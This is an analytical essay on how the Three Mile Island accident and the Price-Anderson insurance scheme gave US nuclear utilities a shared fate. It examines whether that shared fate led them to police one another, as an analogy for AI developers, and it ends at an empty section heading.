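# Shared fate among US nuclear utilities, and whether it would lead AI developers to police one another

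## Nuclear utilities, their regulator and their accident insurance before 1979

Shared fate means that one firm's accident causes losses for firms that had no part in it. The usual example is the American nuclear power industry. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. Nuclear companies elsewhere were harmed in various ways, and by the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees later called them "hostages of each other". Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken up the phrase, arguing that the companies that build the most capable AI models would also all suffer if one of them caused a disaster.

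Reactor owners did not inspect one another before 1979, though some had run reactors for nearly two decades. For the last three of those years, a federal law had also obliged each owner to help pay for any other's accident.

Suppose a reactor in Ohio fails because its owner trained the operators badly, and the federal regulator then orders every plant of that design to shut until its operators have retrained. A Florida company that trained its operators well must close its plant for two months and buy electricity from its neighbours. This is a spillover loss, a loss that one firm's accident causes to another firm in the same industry, and it means the two companies share a fate even if they have never dealt with each other. The Florida company could have protected itself by sending engineers to Ohio beforehand and pressing the managers there to correct the training. Policing means inspection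 backed by this kind of pressure, so advice that the Ohio managers were free to ignore would not count. But policing takes money and can create ill will, and a safer plant in Ohio benefits an owner in Texas as much as the one in Florida. The Texas company may therefore leave the policing to Florida and still get the benefit, which is free riding, and if every owner does the same, no one polices the Ohio plant.

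### The companies and the regulator

A US electric utility in the 1970s was usually a regional monopoly. It owned the power stations and lines in its territory, households there had no other supplier, and a state commission set prices meant to cover its costs and give investors a permitted return. A few reactor owners were public bodies, the largest being the federal Tennessee Valley Authority, but they also had their own territories. Utilities traded surplus power with their neighbours, but a company in Ohio could hardly take customers from one in Carolina. When one utility had an accident, the others could therefore expect almost no rivalry gain, meaning the customers a firm picks up when a competitor gets into trouble. By early 1979 about forty utilities ran about seventy reactors, and most had only one or two.

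The federal government regulated nuclear safety. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), these two duties proved incompatible in a single agency. Congress split the commission in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work in January 1975 solely as a regulator. It wrote the safety rules, inspected plants and licensed them in two steps. A utility first submitted a safety analysis to get a construction permit, which did not require final technical data. After building the plant and satisfying the NRC that it met the safety requirements, the utility received a licence to load fuel and operate. Some plants nevertheless began operating with unresolved safety questions, and NRC inspectors relied heavily on the companies' own records.

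A nuclear utility answered to a state commission for its prices and to a federal commission for its safety. It was hardly accountable to other utilities, except under the law on accident insurance.

### What the Price-Anderson Act made them share

When Congress opened atomic power to private companies in 1954, insurers would cover a reactor for $60 million at most. That was far more than any other American industry could buy, but the damage from a bad accident near a city might exceed it, and the companies balked. Walker and Wellock recount that the chairman of Consolidated Edison said his company would not load fuel into its plant near New York City until the insurance question was settled. A General Electric executive told Congress in 1957 that his firm would stop work on a reactor it was building in Illinois unless Congress passed a law on the matter.

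The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gave the nuclear industry the liability protection it wanted. Reactor owners bought all the private insurance available, $60 million, to cover the first claims after an accident. The federal government promised to cover the next $500 million. Liability was capped at $560 million, and victims could get more only if Congress approved it. Senator Clinton Anderson picked the $500 million figure "rather arbitrarily", Walker and Wellock write, to avoid giving the industry a blank cheque. Nobody had a reliable way to estimate the likely damage.

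In 1965 Congress provided that the government's share of the cover would fall by a dollar for every dollar that private cover grew. By 1975 private insurers offered $125 million, which left $435 million to the Treasury, according to *H.R. 8631*, the White House file on a bill to amend the Act (Cannon, 1975). President Ford had vetoed an earlier version over a constitutional point unrelated to insurance. This one became law on the last day of 1975 and introduced the retrospective premium, called a "deferred premium" in the file. Every owner of a large reactor owes this payment when another owner's accident costs more than that owner's insurance covers.

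When a company has a nuclear accident, its private insurance pays the first claims. If the claims exceed that insurance, all owners of reactors of 100 megawatts or more, including the company that had the accident, split the excess in proportion to the number of reactors they own. In the 1975 version of the scheme, each owner paid at most $5 million per reactor for any one accident, and the government covered whatever remained below the $560 million cap.

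In November 1982, when the eightieth large reactor received its licence, private insurance stood at $160 million and the eighty reactors could be charged $5 million each, or $400 million in total, according to the NRC's 2021 report to Congress on the Act. Together these reached $560 million, so the government's promise to cover these reactors had in effect lapsed. After an accident that caused $320 million of damage, private insurance would have paid half and the owners would have shared the other $160 million, at $2 million a reactor. If the damage had been $560 million, they would have paid the full $5 million a reactor. The owner of one reactor therefore owed at most $5 million for another owner's accident (about $13 million in 2019 dollars, at the NRC's conversion for 1982), and the owner of three owed at most $15 million. A new reactor in those years cost several hundred million dollars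 to build.

The 1975 law backed the owners' duty to pay by letting the NRC arrange a government guarantee against defaults, place liens on a defaulter's property and revenues, and revoke its licence. No owner has ever had to pay. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that no nuclear incident since 1957 has caused public damage above the first layer of insurance. The largest set of claims, from Three Mile Island, came to about $71 million, roughly half the $140 million of private cover that the NRC says was available at the time.

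### Why the premium did not lead to policing

For three years, then, American reactor owners had a shared fate in law, since each was financially liable for accidents at the others' reactors. Yet Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, observes that they did not create a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders) or an effective self-regulatory body until after a catastrophe. He is writing about AI, and raises the nuclear case because some writers propose making AI developers collectively liable for one developer's disaster. He doubts that liability after the event would be enough to make them act together.

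Trout is too sweeping about the mutual. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* dates the first one, the forerunner of today's Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to 1973, two years before the retrospective premium existed. But the owners seem to have founded it for commercial reasons. *The NTPL Insurance Market Today*, which covers nuclear third-party liability insurance, explains that buyers saw little real competition among the existing insurance pools and wanted another source of cover. The mutuals at first insured only damage to a member's own plant, and the pools continued to cover claims from the public. Trout's point therefore holds for the kind of loss that Price-Anderson spread among the utilities. The 1973 mutual makes the puzzle a little harder, because its members already had a financial stake in the condition of one another's plants, yet they founded no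 common inspectorate for another six years. Trout does think that the commercial pool made a real effort to monitor the plants it covered, but this was an insurer checking on its customers, and the operators took no part in it.

The premium was so small that a single owner had little financial reason to pay for inspecting other owners' reactors. Even on the pessimistic assumption that an accident serious enough to require the full $5 million happened once in a hundred years, the average cost to the owner of one reactor would have been $50,000 a year, roughly the pay of two or three engineers in the 1970s. Across seventy reactors, the cost would have been $3.5 million a year, enough to support a serious inspectorate. But an owner with one reactor who hired the inspectors alone would have borne the whole expense and saved at most a seventieth of the loss. Each owner therefore had a strong incentive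 to free ride, and the law did nothing to weaken it.

The premium also fell due only after an accident. The NRC could set a lower figure for a plant based on its size, location and other hazards, as the file in Cannon explains, but better training at one utility would not have lowered another's costs in an ordinary year. Trout gives this some weight, since in his account the owners began to regulate themselves once they had suffered a catastrophe and started paying premiums in advance. A utility might also have hoped that its state commission would let it recover a retrospective premium from customers, which would have left its shareholders with even less at stake.

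Hardly anyone expected to have to pay for a major accident. Walker and Wellock write that from the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission and industry leaders thought the chance of a disastrous accident was remote, though they never ruled it out. When the head of the federal energy research agency urged President Ford to sign the 1975 bill, he could point to a single indemnity payment in eighteen years, of $70,000, after an accident in 1961. Trout draws on research into insurance buying which suggests that people either treat a very small probability as zero or greatly exaggerate it, and the utilities appear to have treated it as zero.

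The idea that nuclear utilities shared a fate was familiar by the mid-1950s, when supporters of nuclear power understood, in Walker and Wellock's words, that an accident "could destroy the industry or at least set it back many years". In March 1975 a technician at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, searching for air leaks with a lighted candle, set fire to the insulation around the electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. It hurt the public image of nuclear power, but the other owners still did not start inspecting one another.

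I would not put equal weight on these explanations.

The ceiling on the premium stayed at $5 million a reactor until 1988, when Congress raised it to $63 million. The utilities had founded INPO nine years earlier, so a bigger premium cannot explain what they did in 1979. Jack Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, suggests that the owners grasped only after Three Mile Island that Price-Anderson had made them each other's insurers, in what he calls a "suicide pact". Their understanding of the law could have changed even though the law had not, but the amounts count against his explanation. A company that could afford a reactor could survive a $5 million bill, and the claims from Three Mile Island were never large enough to draw on the coverage that the owners shared. If they concluded in 1979 that they could ruin one another, they must have had other losses in mind.

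### The Davis-Besse event of 1977

Before 1979 the utilities read little about one another's mishaps, though this takes much less effort than inspecting one another's plants. On 24 September 1977 Toledo Edison's Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio was running at about 9 per cent of full power when it lost part of its normal water supply. In a reactor of this type, water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel, and a tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure steady. A relief valve on top of the tank opened, as designed, and then failed to close.

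Water now escaped through the valve. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer, so the gauge there showed a rising level while the reactor was losing coolant. The operators thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling it. After about twenty minutes they realized that the valve was open, and they blocked the leak by closing another valve. The fuel gave off little heat at such low power and was not damaged.

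Babcock & Wilcox, which made the Davis-Besse reactor, had also supplied the reactors at Three Mile Island. Over the next few months, two of its engineers wrote memos urging the firm to tell its customers to keep the emergency pumps running in such a case. The memos stalled inside the company, and the utilities received no such instruction before the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC also knew of the Davis-Besse event. It collected many reports on reactor operations but had no systematic way of searching them for patterns, and when it studied a mishap, it tended to concentrate on the equipment that had failed and overlook what the operators had done. Less than five months after the Davis-Besse event, it licensed the second reactor at Three Mile Island to operate.

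Toledo Edison had little to gain by warning other utilities, and the owners had no common body responsible for drawing lessons from one company's mishap for the rest. Commercial rivalry cannot explain the silence, since Toledo Edison had no customers to lose to a utility in Pennsylvania. Eighteen months after Toledo Edison's mishap, a relief valve stuck open in the same way at Three Mile Island, where the reactor was close to full power. The operators misread the same gauge and cut back the same pumps, and more than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak.

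## What Three Mile Island cost utilities that had no accident

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut itself down, but its fuel kept giving off heat. As at Davis-Besse, the relief valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency pumps. The water around the top of the core boiled away, and roughly half the fuel melted. Two days later the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people left the area. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. Walker's NRC-sponsored history, *Three Mile Island* (2004), describes a severe crisis that gave the neighbours good reason for alarm but did not release enough radiation to seriously threaten their health.

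General Public Utilities, which owned the plant, lost the damaged reactor for good and faced a clean-up that cost about $1 billion. Its undamaged first reactor did not run again until 1985, as Physics Today's *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close* recounts. Other investor-owned utilities later agreed, through their trade association, to give around $150 million towards the clean-up, though no law required it. They lost a good deal more through the regulator's response and on their own construction projects.

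### Reactors of the same make

Babcock & Wilcox had built seven other reactors then in service in the United States. Duke Power owned three of them, at Oconee in South Carolina, and utilities in Arkansas, California, Florida and Ohio (Davis-Besse) had one each. All seven had steam generators that held little water and boiled dry within minutes if the supply failed, so their operators had less time to act than those at other pressurized-water plants.

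In late April 1979 the NRC's staff concluded that these plants should not run until their owners had made changes. The owners agreed to keep the idle reactors shut and to shut the running ones in turn, and the commissioners confirmed the agreements by order in May. Each utility had to make its backup water supply more reliable, set the reactor to shut down automatically as soon as the normal supply failed, and train its operators on what had happened at Three Mile Island. The Oconee reactors were shut for a few weeks. Davis-Besse and the Florida plant, Crystal River, did not restart until July.

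The cost of substitute power can be traced to the accident more directly than any other loss. Customers in Sacramento paid it in the spring of 1979 because a valve had stuck open at Three Mile Island. But the companies were connected by a shared reactor design, so a utility with Westinghouse or General Electric reactors escaped this loss. If it had spare coal-fired capacity near one of the idle plants, it could even earn a little by selling the power.

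### The licensing pause and the Action Plan

The NRC also stopped issuing operating licences. Its staff were busy with the emergency and then with investigating its causes, and they wanted to review the rules before letting more reactors start. The pause lasted until February 1980 (Benson 2022, *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*), when the Tennessee Valley Authority received permission to run its first Sequoyah reactor at low power. The first full-power licence after the accident went to Virginia Electric's second North Anna reactor in August.

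The eleven-month licensing pause directly hurt only the handful of companies whose reactors were finished or nearly so. A utility that had spent $600 million on a completed plant, financed at 10 per cent a year, would have paid $55 million in interest during the pause, and would have had to generate the missing electricity some other way. A company whose plant was far from finished lost nothing directly, because it didn't need an operating licence yet.

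The Action Plan applied to every nuclear utility. The NRC published it in May 1980 as NUREG-0660, a long list of changes drawn from investigations of the accident. In November it followed with NUREG-0737, which listed the items the commissioners had approved, explained how to comply and set deadlines. Utilities had to install instruments that showed operators directly whether a relief valve was open and how close the cooling water was to boiling. They had to fit radiation monitors that would still work in a serious accident, arrange to sample the coolant after one, and build centres from which engineers could advise the control room operators. They also had to review the layout of the control room.

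Part of the plan concerned plant staff. Before the accident, a candidate could obtain an operator's licence with a high-school education, two years in a power plant and a mark of 70 per cent, according to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, which draws on a 1980 report to a Senate committee. The NRC raised the pass mark and required more training in accidents. It also required every plant to have a technical adviser with an engineering education on each shift. Covering every shift took five or six people, whose combined pay was then more than $100,000 a year. New buildings and safety-grade equipment cost far more, and their cost depended on the plant's age and layout.

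### The bill for one idle reactor

A hypothetical utility that has had no accident owns one 800-megawatt Babcock & Wilcox reactor, which stands idle for three months, or 2,160 hours. At 65 per cent of capacity, the reactor would have produced about 1.12 million megawatt-hours. The utility replaces this power by burning more coal and oil in its other stations and buying the rest from neighbours. This costs $20 a megawatt-hour more than its nuclear fuel would have, or $22.5 million in total. It then spends $20 million on the retrofits in the Action Plan. The $20 and $20 million figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A company that depended on oil might have paid an extra $35 a megawatt-hour, or $39 million in total, for replacement power.

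State commissions decided how much customers and shareholders each paid. Many let a utility automatically pass changes in its fuel and purchased-power costs to customers through a clause in its rates. If the clause covered 90 per cent of the extra cost, customers paid $20.2 million for replacement power and shareholders paid $2.2 million.

Utilities recovered the cost of retrofits more slowly. They could add it to the rate base, the investment that customers repay over the years with a return on top, only after the commission's next rate case. If the wait was a year and the company's cost of capital was 12 per cent, shareholders gave up another $2.4 million.

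Shareholders therefore lost about $4.6 million before tax, while customers paid about $40 million plus the return on the retrofits. The shareholders' loss was slightly less than the $5 million retrospective premium the company would have owed if another owner's accident had used up the whole fund. That premium was too small to make owners inspect one another before 1979, and a temporary shutdown under a friendly commission would have cost them no more.

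If a commission decided that the company should have prevented the outage, it could refuse to let the company charge customers for any of the replacement power, which would raise the shareholders' loss to about $25 million. The California reactor, Rancho Seco, belonged to a municipal utility with no shareholders, so its customers bore the whole cost whether or not its managers were judged to be at fault.

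### Plants under construction

About ninety American reactors held construction permits at the time of the accident, and the costs for these were far larger than for operating plants. When a new requirement arrives halfway through construction, a company may have to pay to tear out work it has already paid for, then pay to do it again. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Benson 2022) reports that an engineering firm that worked on several plants called this a "triple penalty". The company also keeps paying interest on everything it has already built during the rework.

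If a utility had spent $1 billion on an unfinished plant and was financing it at 12 per cent a year, a one-year delay added $120 million. A two-year delay added $254 million, because the unpaid interest also bore interest. Retrofits at $20 million were small by comparison. Regulators generally let the company record the interest as part of the plant's cost, and customers began to repay it when the reactor entered service. Until then the company reported profits on paper but had to borrow the cash. When the plant opened, the commission might decide that management had wasted some of the money and exclude that amount from the rate base. At Diablo Canyon in California, the state's advocates for electricity customers challenged billions of dollars of the cost. A 1988 settlement made the company's income depend on how much power the plant produced.

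The best-known estimate of the accident's effect on construction comes from Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016). They compared reactors finished before the accident with those under construction at the time and finished later. The later group had a median overnight cost 2.8 times as high and took 2.2 times as long to build. Overnight cost excludes interest, as though the plant had been built in a single night. *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, from the Washington think tank AEI, therefore infers that the extra cost came from physical rework and redesign.

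That inference is stronger than the comparison supports. Suppose two companies began similar plants in January 1972. One finishes in six years, before the accident. The other manages the work badly and takes ten, finishing in 1982. Even if the accident had no effect, the second plant would fall into the later group and make that group look slower. Any sample of projects unfinished on a given day contains a disproportionate number of slow ones. Excluding interest does not remove this bias, because a company also pays engineers and builders for longer on a badly run project. The later reactors also tended to be larger, and larger reactors take longer to build, as Benson's worldwide data confirm.

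The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Nuclear Energy Meets Climate Change* cites the same figures and acknowledges that inspections, design changes and added safety equipment after the accident raised costs. But it concludes that regulatory scrutiny was not the main cause of the overall increase, based on an analysis of what utilities paid for containment structures. The ratios of 2.8 and 2.2 therefore measure how much worse things got for plants that were unfinished at the time of the accident, and the accident itself caused only part of that, perhaps a small part.

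### What the accident did not cause

Utilities had overestimated how much electricity their customers would use since the early 1970s. In 1974 they expected peak demand to grow by 7.6 per cent a year over the following decade, but it grew by 2.9 per cent, according to the National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992). A company with a peak of 1,000 megawatts that believed the forecast would have planned for about 2,080 megawatts ten years later, but at the actual rate it needed only 1,330. The 750 megawatts it did not need is most of the output of a large reactor.

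From 1970 to 1974, utilities ordered an average of about 31,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity a year. Once demand slowed, about twice as many units were on order as the country needed, according to the Atlantic Council, a policy institute quoted by the National Research Council. *Nuclear Transition* (Tomain and Dowd Burton, 1987) records that no utility had ordered a reactor since 1978 and that every plant ordered since 1974 had been cancelled. The book dates the industry's transition from the Three Mile Island accident, but by its own evidence the market for new reactors had already failed by then, so the accident could at most have kept it from reviving.

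Utilities cancelled 117 reactor orders between 1972 and 1990, according to industry records cited in *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry* (2000). Roughly fifty of the cancellations came before the accident in March 1979, and the rest came after it. Sources differ by a few cancellations in some years because definitions of an order vary.

The sixty cancellations had causes other than the accident. Many of the plants belonged to companies that had ordered them for demand that never came, and those companies would probably have cancelled some of them anyway. Interest rates also rose at the same time, for reasons unrelated to reactors. A utility that could sell bonds at about 9 per cent in 1978 had to offer well over 14 per cent in 1981, which raised the interest cost of a year's delay on $1 billion of unfinished plant from about $90 million to more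 than $140 million. Some builders were also at fault. The owners of the Zimmer plant in Ohio gave up on it as a nuclear station in 1984, when it was almost complete, after the NRC had halted work over poor construction and falsified records.

The accident may still have been decisive in cases like these. After Three Mile Island, the NRC was less likely to overlook bad welding, and lenders that had just watched General Public Utilities come close to bankruptcy were less likely to finance a troubled plant. Cancellation dates alone can't show how much this mattered, because a company deciding in 1982 whether to finish a half-built reactor faced slack demand, high interest rates and new safety requirements at the same time.

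The public argument over nuclear power also began before the accident. Walker describes a bitter national controversy throughout the 1970s. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to prepare its own assessment of the environmental effects of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland and, by implication, of every other plant. Licensing then stopped for eighteen months.

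### Benson's estimates of the regulatory backlash

Benson's 2021 dissertation, *Three Essays on the Political Economy of Nuclear Power*, tracks how heavy regulation became over time by counting documents in the regulator's files on each reactor and timing each stage of licensing. By these measures, the shift to heavier regulation came in about 1970, nearly a decade before Three Mile Island.

According to the 2022 version of the chapter, reactors licensed to operate before the Calvert Cliffs ruling waited 21 months on average from application to licence, while those whose owners applied after it waited 82 months. The regulator's staff issued 36 new guides on reactor design and construction in 1973, the most in any year, and their revisions of older guides peaked at 30 in 1978. This work slowed in 1979. Benson suggests that the accident may have taken up the staff's time, or that there may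 have been too few new applications to call for more guidance.

A utility normally applied for its operating licence while it was still building the reactor, and the review ran alongside construction, so the 82 months do not mean that finished reactors stood idle for seven years. Many of the later reviews continued through 1979 and into the 1980s, so their length includes any delay the accident added.

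Benson compared reactors only with others whose applications had arrived in the same year, to see whether reviews took longer when the state government filed more documents or the utility made more amendments to its final safety report. An increase of one standard deviation in state filings was associated with a review about 9 per cent longer, and the same increase in amendments with a review about 29 per cent longer. On a review of 82 months, that is about seven and a half months for state filings and two years for amendments. The 9 per cent figure is statistically marginal in the full sample. It rises to 31 per cent among the 43 reactors whose owners applied in 1975 or later.

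Benson does not claim to have shown cause and effect. A review that takes longer for other reasons gives a state more time to file documents and a utility more time to amend its report. Part of the association may therefore exist because delays led to more paperwork.

The design also leaves out most of what one would want to know about Three Mile Island, because it compares reactors of the same vintage. All the owners who applied in 1976 were at about the same point in their reviews when the accident happened. If the accident added a year to every one of those reviews, comparing them would show no effect. Benson's percentages explain why one reactor waited longer than another of the same vintage, but they don't measure the accident's total effect.

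Benson's study of construction times around the world comes closer to isolating the accident's effect. He used a separate term for American reactors that were under construction when the accident happened, and tried to correct for the overrepresentation of slow projects among them. An earlier worldwide study by Csereklyei and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of Three Mile Island or Chernobyl on construction time. Benson reports that his results differ from theirs, as do those of earlier work by Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel on a smaller group of countries. He treats these estimates as incidental to his main question, whether countries with strong regional governments build more slowly. So there is fair evidence that the accident delayed American construction, but much weaker evidence about the length of the delay.

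People in the industry are more confident. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* lists slow licensing and rising equipment and labour prices before 1979, then says that Three Mile Island made the regulatory problem worse "by an order of magnitude". That literally means tenfold, but the licensing record shows no change of that size. The longest construction-permit reviews were for applications made in 1970 and 1971.

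The delays may have improved safety. Among reactors operating after 1984, Benson found that a 1 per cent longer review was associated with about 0.4 per cent fewer reports of minor safety events. If that held across the whole rise in review times, from 21 months to 82, the later reactors would have reported about 42 per cent fewer events than they would have with the shorter reviews. Again, he does not claim to have shown that the longer reviews were the cause. But tighter regulation could hurt a utility while benefiting the people living near its plant and the other utilities that an accident there would have harmed.

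### Who paid for cancelled plants

When a utility abandoned a reactor, it and its state commission had to decide who would pay for the money already spent. Tomain and Dowd Burton found that commissions almost always divided the loss between customers and shareholders. They object on economic grounds that a company has less reason to avoid mistakes if it can pass the cost to customers. The same objection applies to utilities policing one another, since managers have less to gain from preventing another company's accident if their own customers pay for it.

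Shareholders still bore some of the loss. In a common compromise, customers repaid the company's spending over several years, but the company earned no return on the unpaid balance. Suppose a utility had spent $500 million on a reactor before cancelling it, then collected $50 million a year from customers for ten years. It would recover the full $500 million, but at a discount rate of 10 per cent those payments would be worth only $307 million on the day they were agreed. Shareholders would therefore have lost $193 million, or nearly two-fifths of the investment.

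*The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry* finds that commissions generally treated investors favourably, but that share prices still fell when utilities announced that they were abandoning plants. Terms like these help to explain the fall, because investors correctly expected that they would not recover the full amount.

### Losses common to all owners and losses confined to a few

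Only the Action Plan cost every reactor owner money. It applied to old and new plants of every make, however well their owners had trained the staff. Even so, a company with three old reactors paid several times as much as a company with one new one. Every owner also risked stricter regulation in future and public distrust, but in 1979 nobody could calculate what either would cost.

The shutdowns in the spring of 1979 affected five utilities, and the licensing pause affected a handful whose plants were ready to start. Many more companies had reactors under construction and faced delays and redesign. A company that had spent $50 million could abandon its plant, but one that had spent $1 billion had too much invested to do so. A utility that had finished its reactors in the early 1970s and ordered no more lost little beyond what it spent on retrofits.

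The accident's effect on a utility also depended on where its plant was. After the accident the NRC required workable emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of a plant, which in practice let state and local governments obstruct a licence by refusing to take part. Suffolk County and the State of New York did this to the Shoreham plant on Long Island, arguing that nobody could evacuate the island in time. The owner had spent more than $5 billion on Shoreham by the time it agreed to close it, and the plant never produced power commercially. Seabrook in New Hampshire met similar opposition from neighbouring Massachusetts, and its principal owner went bankrupt in 1988. Where the state government welcomed a plant, the utility could meet the same federal rule with some planning and a few sirens. Benson finds that more liberal states tended to file more documents in the proceedings for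 reactors whose owners applied for an operating licence after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, though he did not analyse whether those documents opposed the licence.

The losses large enough to ruin a company thus fell on the owners of unfinished plants, especially in states hostile to the plants, and they depended on demand and interest rates as much as on the accident. Most of these losses came after the utilities set up INPO in December 1979, when the Action Plan was still five months off and Shoreham was still under construction. By then, owners other than Three Mile Island's had paid for a few months of replacement power at five companies and some interest at the plants waiting for a licence, and any further losses were still forecasts.

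## How investors treated other utilities after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Investors began to forecast these losses within days, because a share's price depends on what buyers expect the company to earn for years to come. If they thought the accident in Pennsylvania would cost a utility in Illinois money, they would pay less for its shares in April 1979, a year before the NRC published its Action Plan. Share prices therefore give an early estimate of how far other utilities shared General Public Utilities' losses. Economists disagreed about that estimate and were still studying it ten years after the accident, when Spudeck and Moyer (1989) published *A note on the stock market's reaction to the accident*.

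### How an event study works

A utility's shares may fall after an accident only because the whole market fell. In the week to 1 May 1986, when Americans learned of the Chernobyl disaster, the S&P 500 index dropped 2.8 per cent. Event studies correct for such market-wide movements.

The economist starts with a period before the event, often 200 trading days or more, and fits a line that relates the share's return on each day to the market's:

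R = α + βM + e

Here R is the share's return, M is the market's return, α is the share's average return when the market does not move, and e is the remainder. The slope β, called beta, measures how strongly the share usually follows the market. A share with a beta of 0.5 tends to fall by 0.5 per cent when the market falls by 1 per cent.

For each day after the event, the economist uses this line to predict the share's return and subtracts the prediction from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return, the part that the movement of the whole market does not explain. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return. For a share with an α of zero and a beta of 0.5, three days might look like this:

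| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0% | −0.5% | −2.5% | −2.0% |
| 2 | +0.4% | +0.2% | −0.8% | −1.0% |
| 3 | −0.6% | −0.3% | −0.3% | 0.0% |

The daily returns add up to a fall of 3.6 per cent, of which 3 percentage points are abnormal. The method attributes all 3 points to the accident, so the estimate is wrong if other news about the company arrives on the same days. A short window keeps out unrelated news but misses anything investors learn slowly.

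Because Three Mile Island gave every utility the same event date, it is harder to tell whether their average loss could have arisen by chance. If eighty utilities had each suffered a mishap in a different week, unrelated movements in their share prices would largely have cancelled out. But anything else that affected utilities in the week of the accident, such as a change in interest rates, would have moved their shares together.

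Suppose each company's abnormal return normally varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the returns of the eighty companies are independent, the standard error of their average is 0.17 points, and an average loss of 1 per cent is six times that, far more than chance would produce. If the correlation between any two companies is 0.3, the eighty provide only about as much information as three independent companies, and the standard error rises to 0.83 points. The same loss is then only 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

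One remedy is to treat a group of utilities as a single share and compare its return with its own past variation. *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy* (Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer, 2012) instead estimates the equations for all the companies in a country together and tests their abnormal returns jointly. Comparing utilities that own reactors with utilities that do not also helps, because a change in interest rates affects both groups about equally and drops out of the difference. This comparison is more useful here because it also indicates whether investors expected the accident to hurt all utilities or only some.

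### The fall in share prices in 1979

Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983), in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, studied the daily share returns of 83 utilities and estimated each share's normal behaviour over three years. Aktar (2005), in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island*, reports that they found an average loss of 4 per cent five weeks after the accident. Companies with at least a fifth of their capacity in nuclear plants lost 6.6 per cent, and those running Babcock & Wilcox reactors lost 6.9 per cent.

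For a utility whose shares were worth $1 billion, a 6.6 per cent loss was $66 million, far more than the $5 million per reactor it could have owed under Price-Anderson. But this was not close to ruin, and it was much smaller than the fall in General Public Utilities' own share price, which roughly halved.

The Babcock & Wilcox owners did hardly any worse than other heavily nuclear companies, even though they were the ones that had to shut their reactors that spring. Investors may have assumed that customers would pay for most of the replacement power, as customers often did. They may also have expected the NRC to impose new requirements on reactors of every make, in which case a company's reliance on nuclear power would have mattered more than the make of its reactor.

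In another 1983 study, Hill and Schneeweis examined 64 utilities listed on the New York Stock Exchange, 34 with nuclear plants and 30 without. They used monthly returns, which are an imprecise measure here because the accident happened with only three trading days left in March. Even so, Ferstl and colleagues report, the nuclear companies had statistically significant negative abnormal returns in both March and April, while the other companies' losses were not significant.

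Aktar later found that the average loss for 88 utilities was just under 1 per cent over the first four trading days, from the Wednesday of the accident to the following Monday. If his sample is comparable with that of Bowen and colleagues, most of the 4 per cent loss came later in April, as investors learned how the NRC would treat the reactors that had not failed.

### A study that found no loss

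Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, a working paper from the University of Illinois, reached a different result. They took weekly returns for 60 weeks on either side of the accident and compared 17 utilities that operated reactors of their own with 28 that had no nuclear investment. In both groups the cumulative abnormal return wandered around zero. General Public Utilities' total fell to −121.6 per cent after a year. (A sum of weekly percentages can pass −100. A share that halves three times has a total of −150 per cent but keeps an eighth of its value.)

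They then ran a second test, called intervention analysis, which allows a share's beta to change at the time of the accident and corrects for any tendency of one week's return to predict the next. On this test, none of the utilities, including General Public Utilities, had a significant abnormal return after the accident. The published version, *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (Chen, Linke and Zumwalt, 1986), presents these findings as contradicting Bowen and colleagues.

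The test is probably not sensitive enough, because it found no significant loss even at the company that owned the melted reactor. It measures the average abnormal return over 60 weeks, so it spreads a sudden fall in April 1979 across more than a year. The nuclear group's weekly returns had a standard deviation of 2.1 per cent after the accident, which gives the 60-week average a standard error of about 0.27 points. To be significant, the average loss had to exceed roughly half a point a week, or more than 30 per cent over the period. A fall of 6.6 per cent was far too small to meet that threshold. For General Public Utilities, whose shares were much more volatile, the total loss had to reach about 120 per cent, but it was 86.8 per cent at the end of the period.

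The first test has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues plotted the cumulative returns on a scale from −150 to +150 per cent, where a fall of 6.6 per cent is barely visible. They also left out of both groups any utility whose only nuclear plants were still under construction, although such companies had a great deal to lose.

Two of the three, Linke and Zumwalt, had described the short-term fall in *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital* (1980). The paper compared the prices of 17 nuclear utilities and 44 others up to October 1979. After the accident, prices dropped rapidly for the nuclear utilities but not for the others. After six to eight weeks, the two groups' prices seemed to move together again much as before, though the average gap between them was smaller.

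There is good evidence that investors marked down nuclear utilities in the spring of 1979 by several per cent more than other utilities. It is less clear that the markdown lasted. A brief fall in share price does little harm to a company that isn't selling shares, but utilities building reactors often had to sell them. If such a utility issued $50 million of new shares at prices 6.6 per cent too low, its existing shareholders lost a little over $3 million to the buyers.

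### Whether nuclear utilities became riskier to own

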